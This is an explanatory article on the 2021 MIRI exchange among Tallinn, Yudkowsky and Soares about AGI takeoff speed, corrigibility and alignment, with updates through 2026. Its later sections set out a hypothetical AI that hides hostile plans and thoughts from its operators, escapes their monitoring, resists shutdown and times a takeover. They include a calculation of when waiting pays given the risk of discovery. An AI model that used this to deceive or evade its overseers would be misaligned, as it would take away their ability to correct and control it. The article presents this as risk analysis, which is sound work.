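# Jaan Tallinn's 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on how AGI would think and why it might end in disaster

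## The exchange and the debate it grew out of

"Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition" is a written exchange from September 2021 about how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would think and why it might end in disaster. An AGI is an AI that can learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a human, from drafting a contract to repairing a power station's software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of such systems, published the exchange on 29 November 2021.

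The exchange was mainly between the investor Jaan Tallinn and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. On 18 September Tallinn shared a Google Doc of comments on a debate between Yudkowsky and another researcher, Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky answered individual passages in the margins the same day, and Tallinn replied to many of the answers. Later that day Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, posted his own notes on the debate. Tallinn praised them, but he and Soares said nothing else to each other. Ngo contributed only a short note, on 20 September, saying that he had updated his summary of the debate and was halfway through a document on his own view of intelligence, with some specific scenarios he thought safe. MIRI dates the log to 18–20 September in its index, but Tallinn and Yudkowsky continued one thread until the 27th.

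Tallinn wrote his document to show the debaters how they were coming across to a reader, and he thought he had very probably misunderstood some things. He put their points into his own metaphors so that they could check his understanding against theirs. Yudkowsky's answers are often many times longer than the remarks that prompted them. Rob Bensinger collected the log with the others from that autumn in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. MIRI left them all nearly unedited, so they include jokes, exaggerations and half-finished thoughts.

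### The participants and their stakes

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype. He told Hsu, a physicist who interviewed him for a podcast in 2026, that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, wrote software to make them easier to read, and eventually sent Yudkowsky a cold email. They met in 2009. Tallinn later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, both of which work on threats to human survival. He therefore came to the 2021 debate as a friendly, longtime reader of Yudkowsky, and he questioned Yudkowsky's case from a position fairly close to it.

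He was also an early investor in two companies trying to build AGI, DeepMind and Anthropic. According to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021), he led Anthropic's $124 million Series A round in May 2021, less than four months before he wrote his comments.

The investments are relevant to one passage of the log. In the debate, Yudkowsky had described GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting program, as a memoriser of shallow patterns without a real core of reasoning. Tallinn guessed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would disagree. He imagined Amodei's view to be that even advanced reasoning is pattern matching, and that GPT-3 lacked only power. Yudkowsky declined to discuss this, writing that he did not have the kind of trusted relationship with Anthropic or DeepMind in which he would argue specifics if he thought they were wrong about such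 a thesis. Tallinn said he hadn't expected him to discuss it.

There is a case for that caution. Yudkowsky had told Ngo two weeks earlier that he was reluctant to speculate in print about clever ways to reach AGI, and a good rebuttal might have hinted at one. But his caution leaves unanswered a serious objection to his view, raised by a man who had invested in both companies.

Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He thinks that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult and that the field has made almost no progress on it. Soares moderated the debate with Ngo and shares most of Yudkowsky's outlook. The two later wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which Soares discussed in *EP 327* of The Jim Rutt Show. Ngo was more hopeful. He agreed that humans would struggle to align an arbitrarily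 capable AI, but he expected AIs to be doing most of that work by the time it got so hard, and he took the previous decade's progress as a sign that the problem might be easier than people had feared.

The AI of 2021 looks primitive now. GPT-3 could continue a text fluently but became incoherent over long passages. DeepMind's MuZero mastered Go, chess and Atari games by learning a model of each game and using it to plan. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had just made it possible to predict the shapes of most proteins. ChatGPT came out a year after MIRI published the log.

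### The argument from the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and Ngo debated in a chat channel on 5, 8 and 14 September. Ngo did not accept Yudkowsky's conclusion and Tallinn had doubts, but everyone in the log treats the same argument as the one to accept or reject.

The debate begins with how long the world would have after someone builds an AGI that would become dangerously superhuman if given more computing power. Yudkowsky thought that, in the best case, only a very few groups would have the technology for the first three months to two years, and they might all have the sense not to give it that power. In a chat with anonymous guests early that month, which MIRI (2021) published on 11 November, he imagined the technology then spreading to Facebook's AI lab, to hobbyists at home, and to intelligence agencies stealing the code from one another, until one of them gave it more computing power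 and everyone died. The debaters call this the acute risk period, the time when someone could build a world-destroying AI and nothing yet prevents it.

To end that period, someone has to carry out what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a single feat, done with an AI's help, that stops anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is releasing microscopic self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He used it to show how drastic the act would have to be and how far outside ordinary politics it would fall. He was not proposing to do it, and he would not name the act he had in mind, which he thought would be easier to do safely.

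Yudkowsky reasoned that if people could manage such a feat without an AI, they could do it today, and he knew of no feat like that. The AI would therefore have to come up with something people can't.

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialist" for any system that picks actions by the outcomes it predicts they will have. This use of the term is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Such a system searches through possible actions, predicts their results, and scores those results to find an action that scores high. A chess program, for example, tries out moves in its model of the board, follows each some way ahead, and plays the one that leads to the best position. A pivotal act would need the same procedure applied to a model of the real world, including the people in it.

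Ngo looked for a way to search for plans without the danger. He asked about a planner that only answers hypothetical questions about what would achieve a given goal in a given situation, and leaves humans to carry out the plans. Yudkowsky granted that it might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he said it would become the dangerous system, with no other change, once it was given a description of the actual world. He also didn't think it mattered much that humans would carry out the plans, because a plan's danger comes from how strong a search it took to find it. If an AI designs a molecular machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to the laboratory itself or a person retypes the sequence into an email.

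The remaining step concerns how engineers make these systems. They don't write the reasoning by hand. They use gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error. If a network looks at a photograph of a cat and answers "dog", the method works out how a small change in each number would affect the error and then moves every number slightly in the helpful direction:

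new number = old number − step size × slope of the error

Engineers repeat this an enormous number of times, choosing the task and the measure of error but not how the network solves the task. Yudkowsky expected that on hard problems, which break up into many subproblems, training would tend to produce general methods that work for all of them before it produced a separate trick for each. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. The system will also be able to drive blue cars, even though nobody asked for that, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought designing nanotechnology and outwitting people overlap in much the same way.

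To check by looking inside the network, engineers would need transparency, the ability to read what an AI is computing or thinking and not just watch what it does. An observer of a transparent chess program could see it evaluating a queen sacrifice before it moved a piece. Nobody could do anything close to that with GPT-3, which consisted of 175 billion numbers.

When Ngo summarized Yudkowsky as saying that things were impossible, Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected the wording to "by default" or "I don't currently see how to". He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believed two plus two made five, but he worried that nobody would have the hundred years. He also conceded that if proving a single mathematical theorem a little beyond human reach could save the world, a fairly shallow system might do it, and he would switch to that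 line of research at once.

That concession shows how much the argument depends on its first half, the claims that there is a deadline and that a drastic act is needed. Those claims are as much about governments, companies and leaks as about minds. Ngo suspected that he and Yudkowsky also disagreed about geopolitics, but he steered the talk toward cognition because he thought both of them had more to offer there. The debate therefore tested the claims about search fairly hard but barely tested those about politics.

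### Soares's laser analogy

If an AI has to be a powerful planner, the obvious safeguard is an off switch. Researchers want such an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it is disposed to let its operators correct it or shut it down, even when that defeats its current goal. A corrigible cleaning robot stops when its owner presses the button, even if half the floor is still dirty. In notes he wrote for the debaters on 12 September, Soares tried to explain why Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with strong planning.

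Soares started from bad plans. Someone whose plan trades five oranges for two apples, and later two apples for four oranges, ends up one orange poorer. A plan full of such missteps will not achieve anything difficult. Without them, the parts of the plan begin to work together, like the light waves in a laser, which travel in step and keep the beam narrow over a long distance. Such a plan looks as though one consistent set of preferences governed it, and he pointed to mathematical theorems connecting the lack of missteps to consistent preferences. The theorems do not determine what those preferences are.

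A plan to keep every group on Earth from building a lethal AI is like a beam aimed at a small, distant target, with fog and mirrors in the way. To work, the plan has to include ways of refocusing the beam and bringing it back on course. But when operators shut the AI down, they scatter the beam as fog would, and when they give it a new goal, they redirect it as a mirror would. They are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause. Soares called such a plan a very unnatural sort of object.

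Yudkowsky liked the analogy but drew a harsher lesson from it. He thought that even a careful designer could fail to make a system corrigible, because what makes a plan powerful also works against corrigibility. He recalled a workshop at which a roomful of people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down and would not manoeuvre them into doing so. Every proposal failed. A few days of failure is weak evidence that no design exists, though, and Soares allowed that someone with real mastery could build a mind whose plans always failed in one chosen respect. He doubted that anyone would manage this in time.

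Soares thought Ngo's position was roughly that all of this about lasers could be true and saving the world might still not require one. He imagined Ngo replying that the success of systems like GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 was a reason to think people could save the world with something much less like a laser. Soares expected such systems neither to save the world nor to destroy it.

### The questions in the log

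When Tallinn opened his Google Doc six days later, he first asked how fast an AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and whether anyone would have time to steer. He and Yudkowsky ended up dividing the process into a slide, an edge and a fall.

He then asked Yudkowsky to be more concrete than the debate had been. If an ordinary training run produced an AI that plotted against its operators, he wanted to know how it would come to hide the plotting and whether further training could stop it.

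Soares believed Ngo had been trying to ask whether an AI could be strong enough to end the acute risk period but still too weak to be dangerous itself, and if not, why Yudkowsky was so sure. Soares addresses that question in his notes.

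## How fast an AI would pass human ability

Tallinn thought the debate depended mostly on the shape of the space of possible thinking systems. He pictured each system as a point on a surface with a "pit of generality" somewhere in it. As he understood Yudkowsky, a system that gets close enough to the edge of the pit is bound to keep improving until the result is a catastrophe. He wanted to know if he had understood this correctly.

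Tallinn put Ngo in the opposite camp, along with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year and had long argued that AI would advance gradually. He understood them to believe that the pit might exist, but that the descent would be slow and messy, giving people many chances to steer.

### Slide, edge and fall

Yudkowsky replied that Tallinn had conflated two claims. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that an AI above some threshold of ability could go on to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. He was much less sure what would happen before an AI reached that threshold. Performance might at times rise sharply just because engineers added processors or training time, and such a rise might or might not be enough to reach the threshold.

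The two men agreed to call the stretch of fast scaling "the slide," the threshold of self-sustaining improvement "the edge," and the climb to superintelligence after it "the fall." Yudkowsky added that methods that scale easily tend to produce interesting results first, so the first impressive AI is also likely to be one that someone can push over the edge.

To estimate how capable an AI must be to make itself superintelligent, Yudkowsky imagined that John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, could think at very high speed, read his own source code, and test changes on copies of himself. Yudkowsky thought von Neumann could then very likely make himself superintelligent. He was confident that any AI well above von Neumann's level could do the same, and less confident the further an AI was below it. He thought people noticeably less clever than von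 Neumann might manage it too, and that an AI made of separately testable parts might start from below human level.

Yudkowsky didn't want anyone to treat his uncertainty as a reason to expect a high edge. He had debated the economist Robin Hanson on the same subject years earlier, and deep learning had since advanced earlier and faster than the view he defended then had implied.

Tallinn noticed a possible reason for a slower takeoff in the von Neumann example. A mind that edits itself might damage its own goals, so an AI taking off would have its own alignment problem. Yudkowsky had mentioned this in passing as a reason for von Neumann to be cautious. Neither of them tried to estimate how much it would slow the takeoff.

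Yudkowsky thought an AI's rise past human ability could take months, or maybe a couple of years. If it took much longer, he would wonder why a technology that scaled better hadn't come along and started a new rise. Tallinn had attributed to him the idea that an AI would transform the solar system within days. Yudkowsky said this applied only after superintelligence, and not necessarily to the start of the rise.

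He conceded that the definitions were loose. If disaster struck suddenly on a single day, a gradualist could still say afterwards that the process had begun in 2011 with DeepMind. But loose definitions also help Yudkowsky, because anyone can redescribe one long process as several short ones.

### Why evolution stopped at the edge

The main evidence for the pit is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In Tallinn's telling, evolution slightly tweaked a brain full of "banana classifiers", and soon there were rovers on Mars. He more or less accepted the argument, but could not understand why human intelligence had then stayed at about the same level. If the edge of the pit is very sharp, evolution could have gone most of the way to superintelligence by itself. Instead it made little progress for roughly 100,000 years, while people slowly accumulated the knowledge they would need to build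 new minds.

Yudkowsky had three possible answers. The gains from scaling up the brain may have run out before humans became capable enough for further progress to be easy. People who invent things like science may capture so little of the benefit that natural selection hardly favors them. Or humans may have reached the point where further progress is easy, and building AGI is that progress.

Tallinn argued that natural selection would have favored a superintelligence whose only goal was to copy itself, yet evolution got stuck at human intelligence for at least ten thousand generations. AI had also been advancing for years, which he took as independent evidence that its progress would not be too fast. Yudkowsky granted that evolution's stall was at least a hint of this. But he pointed out that biology could never have produced GPT-3, so evolution's failure to get further doesn't show that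 engineers will be slow to do so.

Readers of the published log also disagreed about the stall. One thought culture had overtaken genes, since a tribe can pick up a better way to hunt within a few generations. Another denied that there had been a stall, because ten thousand generations is a short time on evolution's timescale. That is fair as biology, but it can't be turned into a forecast because nobody knows how much evolutionary time corresponds to a year of engineering.

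### AlphaGo and the smooth curves

Yudkowsky often describes the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as a tiny step on a long scale of intelligence. If he is right, an AI should cross the human range almost at once. Tallinn objected that AI had taken decades to do this in board games. Yudkowsky called this the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff and offered AlphaGo as an example. DeepMind's program won its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol but lost one game. If it had been crossing the human range very quickly, the match would probably not have fallen in the short period when a human could still beat it.

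Tallinn and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AlphaGo's victory had been predictable. Tallinn had heard that Go programs improved mostly smoothly on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 76 percent of games. Yudkowsky asked why, if the victory was clear from the curves, superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate prediction) had given it only a 20 percent chance. He suspected that people had found data afterwards that made the curve look neat.

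As a counterexample, one reader replied that six weeks before the match they were buying a computer-Go contract on a prediction market at 80 cents on the dollar, which implies about an 80 percent chance of a payout. This suggests that at least one person expected the result, but one bettor is a very small sample.

Christiano gave a fuller answer three days after Tallinn's comments, in a separate debate with Yudkowsky. He had a graph of progress in Go from 2014, so nobody could have fitted it to AlphaGo in hindsight. He put the old rate of progress at about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind rated its best later system about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012:

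3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of ordinary progress

DeepMind reached Lee Sedol's level at Go in about five years, 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano's best guess was about ten years ahead. He had first argued that beating the best human was no great leap, but now admitted he had understated how much of the jump was needed to reach Lee Sedol's level.

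A ten-year jump is a large concession for a gradualist. Christiano defended his view by arguing that hardly anyone had been investing in Go, so a serious effort could produce a sudden advance. Where large sums are at stake, he said, companies have already made the easy improvements, so jumps become rare. This is a better argument than pointing to the smoothness of any particular curve, and it implies that AI should have become less prone to jumps as investment grew.

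### Propeller planes and chances to steer

Christiano's related reply to the chimpanzee argument was that evolution produced a sudden jump because it wasn't selecting for general intelligence, whereas the AI industry is aiming for it. Tallinn couldn't see how that helped, and wrote that driving fast towards a cliff does not cushion the fall.

Yudkowsky tried to put Christiano's argument more sympathetically. In his version, evolution stumbled on a jet engine while making something else, but a human industry earns money from any increase in speed, so it would build crude propeller planes long before jets, and the world would have time to adjust. Yudkowsky accepted a weak version of this and called GPT-3 a paper aeroplane, but he didn't believe that the propeller planes would transform the economy before someone built the jet. Tallinn suspected that Yudkowsky still wasn't presenting the argument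 at its full strength.

In the later debate, Christiano considered how long a given AI would take to improve itself to superintelligence. He expected an AI that needed two years to appear years before one that needed only two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower one would come first but disagreed about the length of the gap.

A slow transition would help only if people used the time. Yudkowsky was often willing to expect a slow, messy period before the critical point, with odd, half-capable AIs affecting the world for a long time. He doubted that this would give people many chances to steer the outcome, because he couldn't recall a time in history when slow, messy events gave well-meaning people plenty of chances and everything turned out great. Tallinn agreed that this put the burden of proof on those who expected such chances to lead to a good outcome.

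A reader suggested the ozone hole and the Y2K bug, the fault that threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Both are real counterexamples, but chemical companies could replace the gases that destroyed ozone, and programmers knew the date their software would fail. Nobody has a comparable fix or date for AI. In 2026 Tallinn offered Hsu two precedents of his own. He said that companies could have profited from human cloning but hadn't done it, and that a great deal of deliberate effort had gone into stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear case is closer to AI, since governments wanted the weapons and still limited them.

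### Would the economy show it coming?

Gradualists expect AI to speed up economic growth well before it becomes uncontrollable. A common test of this view is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before AI takes over. That would require growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with a usual rate of around 3 percent.

Yudkowsky did not expect this. He distinguished the core of an economy, where products help to make more products, from everything else people buy. Better steel makes better machines, which can farm more land and so feed more steelmakers. Someone who went back to the Middle Ages and sold synthetic gemstones might get very rich, and measured output might rise, but the gems would not increase the harvest. Bringing a cheaper way to make iron would lead to growth that produced more growth.

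He thought AI companies would mostly sell gemstones. Anyone can sell an animated AI companion without much trouble from regulators, but permission to build a house is hard to get whatever technology the builder has. The world might end while a company was still trying to win its first big contract for an AI to lay bricks. Similarly, a vaccine that an AI designed in a day would still have to wait for approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The economy could therefore look normal until very late, even as laboratories moved quickly.

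Tallinn agreed that output might lag, but he doubted that bureaucracy could hold it back everywhere. He cited Apple under Steve Jobs, Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX, and China under Deng Xiaoping as examples. Yudkowsky replied that many of these took longer than four years. Tallinn had checked China's growth curve under Deng and found it unexciting, though he still believed that some people and organisations would get around the obstacles.

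Since then, world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years. That fits Yudkowsky's forecast but doesn't rule out the gradualists' forecast, because the fast growth could still come. Spending on AI also complicates the test, because it raises measured output whether or not AI makes anybody else more productive. Tallinn told Hsu that AI infrastructure and the energy to run it cost roughly $1 trillion a year.

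Both men wanted a better picture of this period. Yudkowsky proposed giving specialists in economics and politics a set of scenarios, each with a few seemingly random new AI abilities, and asking them to play out how the world would really react. He wanted people who would imagine a pandemic and ask what happens if officials ban hospitals from testing for the disease, rather than AI researchers who would assume that everyone adopts a useful invention at once. Tallinn said the Future of Life Institute would be well placed to organise this and added it to his list of projects for after the debate, once pandemic travel restrictions had eased.

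### The pace of progress in 2026

Counting from GPT-3, the slide has lasted more than six years, well beyond the couple of years Yudkowsky had in mind. He could reply that a new slide began in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives that reply some support. It compared how well different curves predicted four measures of AI ability, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models.

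A more abrupt change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss. This measures how badly a raw model predicts text, before engineers train it to reason or follow instructions:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on the same sample of its code. Loss measures a model's prediction error, so a perfect predictor would score zero. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

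This is what a runaway rise in AI ability would look like, but the speed-up would suggest that one was near only if it came from AI improving AI. There is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power in quick succession. gw did not claim to know that this was true, but thought it should be the default explanation until there was a better one.

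In 2026, another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist (2024), made a similar case from a broader index of AI ability. The post appeared on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page started in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI were speeding up its own development, one would expect the gains to build on each other, but each company's rate jumped once and then stayed roughly constant. The data are sparse, but they look more like companies adopting the same technique at different times than like the start of self-accelerating progress.

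Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and warned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reported Kaplan's example that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), yet o3 was much better at mathematics.

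The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indexes of ability. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Measurement is also getting harder in general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) for the skills that AI would need to do AI research. This is awkward for gradualists, who are relying on a readable curve for warning.

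### Christiano and Tallinn in 2026

Christiano has become much more worried about speed. Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that he had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit to work on safety oversight. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

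He starts with AI taking over all of AI research, which he thought could easily be several months to several years away. Better AI researchers would then build still better ones. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than there has been since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He put the overall risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and called these numbers subjective.

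This brings him closer to Yudkowsky on how fast the final stage of AI progress could go, but he hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's whole view. In 2021 he already thought that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within a couple of years, and he considered alignment dangerous at any speed. He also still thinks people can influence the outcome. He wrote that AI companies could substantially reduce the risk by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers, although he thought that governments would have to coordinate to reduce it to an acceptable level.

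Tallinn's urgency has changed more than his beliefs. In 2021 he already thought that an accident in an AI lab was the most likely form of doom, but he was far less confident than Yudkowsky, mostly because he was confused about human intelligence and culture. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under control, as Dina reported. He said that AI was helping to build more AI and that this had to stop.

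Tallinn wanted governments to temporarily halt the training of new models while existing ones stayed in use, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). He had also supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. He told Hsu that the institute chose a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause would happen without government intervention.

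He has also become more interested in what might happen before anyone builds an unstoppable superintelligence. He told Hsu that there might first be an AI just barely able to sustain itself or do massive damage, and tempted to try. Events could then go very differently from what arguments about superintelligence predict.

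## How an AI might come to hide hostile plans, and why training might not stop it

In the 2021 log, Tallinn doubted that an AI taking over would hurry. AlphaGo played to maximize its chance of winning, even if that meant winning more slowly. He thought an AI might treat humanity the same way, and called this "slow motion doom". Yudkowsky agreed about the AI's priorities but thought the process wouldn't look slow to people. He expected the AI to conceal every hostile step while its chance of success rose from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9999. For perhaps a week, people would have already lost without knowing it, and then everyone would die within a few seconds.

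In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI kills people because they could build a rival AI. Tallinn had overlooked that people would still be a threat, and he wondered if they could use this to influence the AI. Yudkowsky doubted it, because a superintelligence would see through a bluff and might be able to strike first without warning. Even if the AI made a promise, people could not check that it would keep its word once they could no longer threaten it.

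Tallinn saw no obvious flaws in the scenario, but he asked how it would begin and what it would mean for an ordinary training experiment to enter a treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in his book *Superintelligence*, an AI behaves well while it is weak, then acts against its operators once it expects to win.

### From overt plotting to the end

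Yudkowsky divided the turn into phases. In one, overt plotting, the AI has worked out that taking control of its surroundings would serve its goal, but not that it should hide this from its operators. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would realize these two things in that order, and that it might become much more capable in between. During that time, people could catch it. He expected them to find a reason to carry on anyway, perhaps after training away the visible signs, and he refused to guess at their excuses in case he supplied some.

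The AI moves on to hide and bide, concealing its aims and waiting, once it understands its operators well enough to expect better results that way. Yudkowsky thought this would come earlier in an AI trained to predict human writing, as GPT-3 already was, because such writing is full of people guessing what other people think.

The escape phase begins when waiting looks riskier to the AI than acting, for example because it expects its operators to erase and replace it. It might then copy itself somewhere they can't watch. Yudkowsky thought a sensible AI would usually wait until it was sure of getting away with it. He thought a young AI loose on the internet sounded like the start of a science-fiction film, though he didn't rule it out. Even after escaping, the AI could keep hiding.

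In the doomed phase, the AI correctly estimates its chance of victory at above 90 percent but keeps waiting for better odds. The terminal phase begins when waiting longer would do the AI more harm than good, and the AI acts.

Yudkowsky was more confident about the ending than about the order of events leading to it. He suspected that he was biased towards neat, predictable steps and that something more chaotic might happen earlier. But he didn't expect an early disaster to make governments take the danger seriously. Covid-19 had killed about 600,000 Americans by then, and he thought American institutions had changed very little in response. Tallinn accepted that once an AI was hiding its plans and biding its time, Yudkowsky's prophecy had for practical purposes come true.

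### How long it pays to wait

The last two phases depend on a trade-off that readers can put numbers on. Because space is expanding, distant galaxies keep passing out of reach of anything that sets off from Earth. An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible therefore loses a little by waiting. One reader took a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. A year has about 526,000 minutes:

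1 ÷ (5 billion × 526,000) ≈ 4 in 10^16 lost per minute

People might also discover the AI or start a rival one while it waits. Waiting another minute pays only if:

proportional rise in the odds of success > share of universe lost + risk of discovery or a rival

The galaxies lost by waiting would give an AI little reason to hurry. An AI with a 99 percent chance of success could wait about 50 million years to gain the last percentage point before the loss of galaxies cancelled the gain. At 99.9999 percent, it could still wait about 5,000 years to gain the remainder.

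Human interference matters far more. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people discover the AI and stop it, or start a rival that defeats it. If the AI's chance of success is 99 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by about a tenth of a percentage point a day. At 99.9 percent, the AI has only a tenth of a point left to gain, so it might as well act. Yudkowsky likewise thought that the prospect of a rival would matter more than the loss of galaxies and would make the AI act sooner.

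Another reader asked whether discovery would matter if the AI could attack as soon as anyone moved against it. In that case, being caught would only force the AI to act with the same chance of success it already had, so waiting would carry little risk. Good monitoring makes waiting risky for the AI only while its operators can still defeat it.

### The nanotechnology dispute

Yudkowsky thought an AI could be nearly certain of winning because he expected it to have nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI wins by using microscopic self-replicating machines made of a diamond-like material. He offered this as a lower bound, since a superintelligence should do at least as well as any plan a human can describe, though the bound holds only if the plan would work.

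Two years later, a computational physicist who simulates matter at that scale looked into the idea and found that the closest real research had stalled. A group that started in the early 2000s had hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but it published almost nothing but theory. Its one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of its surface, and switched to silicon. Moriarty thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. The physicist guessed it would take at least 60 years at the current pace, and noted that Yudkowsky had predicted in 1999 that such technology would arrive by 2010.

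Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because people got stuck on the lack of a known way to assemble diamond. The physicist pointed out that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

Another reader thought the pace of human research was irrelevant and asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 percent, and the chance of one made of diamond-like material at only 5 percent. The physicist thought that experiments would still be the bottleneck, because an AI would have to work through human laboratories or get people to help build automated ones.

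If the physicist is right, the AI could still be dangerous, but it would need people's factories and goodwill for longer. People would have more chances to notice while it hid its plans and bided its time. One commenter suggested that if a weakly superhuman AI had to rely on robot factories, people might get two or three tries at alignment.

### Is hiding a different kind of computation?

Tallinn could easily imagine a machine-learning system plotting overtly. Engineers train such systems to search for actions that score well, and the search finds a plot when the available actions include changing what the operators believe.

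Hiding plans seemed to Tallinn to be a different kind of computation. The main search would somehow have to pass its work to a second, disguised search. Training would have to find and reward that second search, which would have to account for the AI itself as well as the people and tools observing it. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain how gradient descent could produce this.

He also had a tactical reason for asking. He said that many AI researchers stop listening when an argument starts with "if I were an AI, I would...", because they take it for anthropomorphism. He had once won over a prominent sceptic with a talk that presented the off-switch problem as a brute-force search in a gridworld, a toy world made of squares.

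Yudkowsky answered with a ladder of five planners. They are easier to follow with an example, such as an AI that schedules a warehouse's deliveries:

1. The planner repeats whatever worked before. It plots only if training happened to reward plotting.
2. The planner can imagine. It uses its model of the world to find new actions, such as a route no driver has tried.
3. The planner also looks far ahead. It might accept a bad week of deliveries for the sake of a better month.
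4. The planner hides its actions. It has worked out that managers exist and that they would react badly to signs of a plot.
5. The planner hides its thoughts. It has worked out that managers can read its reasoning and how they would respond to it.

Tallinn could match the first four steps to techniques he knew. Step 1 is a system that learns from rewards without modeling its world. Step 2 is tree search, which MuZero used to plan. Step 3 needs a deeper search that keeps its state between rounds, and step 4 needs a world model that includes people. This answered much of his objection, since an AI could hide its actions using the same search it used for everything else.

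Tallinn got stuck on step 5. He could imagine it in the abstract but couldn't have programmed even a gridworld example, and Yudkowsky agreed that this step was much harder to specify. Yudkowsky thought the move from step 3 to step 4 was almost trivial, and that the largest jumps were from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5. A reader later proposed a mathematical setting for step 5, but nobody in the discussion built a working model. Yudkowsky advised Tallinn to leave step 5 out when talking to sceptics and ask them what would happen if transparency never improved, since an AI has no need to hide its thoughts if nobody can read them.

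### Why training might remove only the visible plotting

Yudkowsky also thought an AI's thoughts could become hidden in a much simpler way, without the AI knowing that anyone was reading them. Engineers would build a detector for bad thoughts and train the AI not to have them. He expected this correction to be shallow, while the rest of the training, on hard problems, went deep enough to produce imaginative planning. Training would then remove the bad thoughts the detector caught and leave the ones it missed.

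Yudkowsky made a similar argument about training an AI to be corrigible. Machine-learning engineers usually train a system on one set of examples, check it on a second (the validation set), and save a third for a final test. He imagined operators training an AI not to plot on simple tasks, then checking it on harder ones where they could still see a plot. He predicted that the plotting would return and that the operators would try one method after another until one passed the check.

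But if they try enough methods, one may pass by luck. Suppose a useless method has a 5 percent chance of passing the check, and the operators try 20 of them:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent chance that at least one passes

The final test comes when an AI can hide its plots and is strong enough to win, and people can't repeat it. Yudkowsky expected many operators to do even worse, by training on the tasks they should have saved for checking, ignoring a failed check, or never running one. If they no longer saw any plotting, they would congratulate themselves, even though the AI might only have learned to hide it.

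He complained that nobody else in AI safety had spelled this out, and compared the field unfavourably with science-fiction writers. One reader called the material fairly mundane, because researchers including Christiano, Rohin Shah and a team at DeepMind had already written about training that fails in unfamiliar situations.

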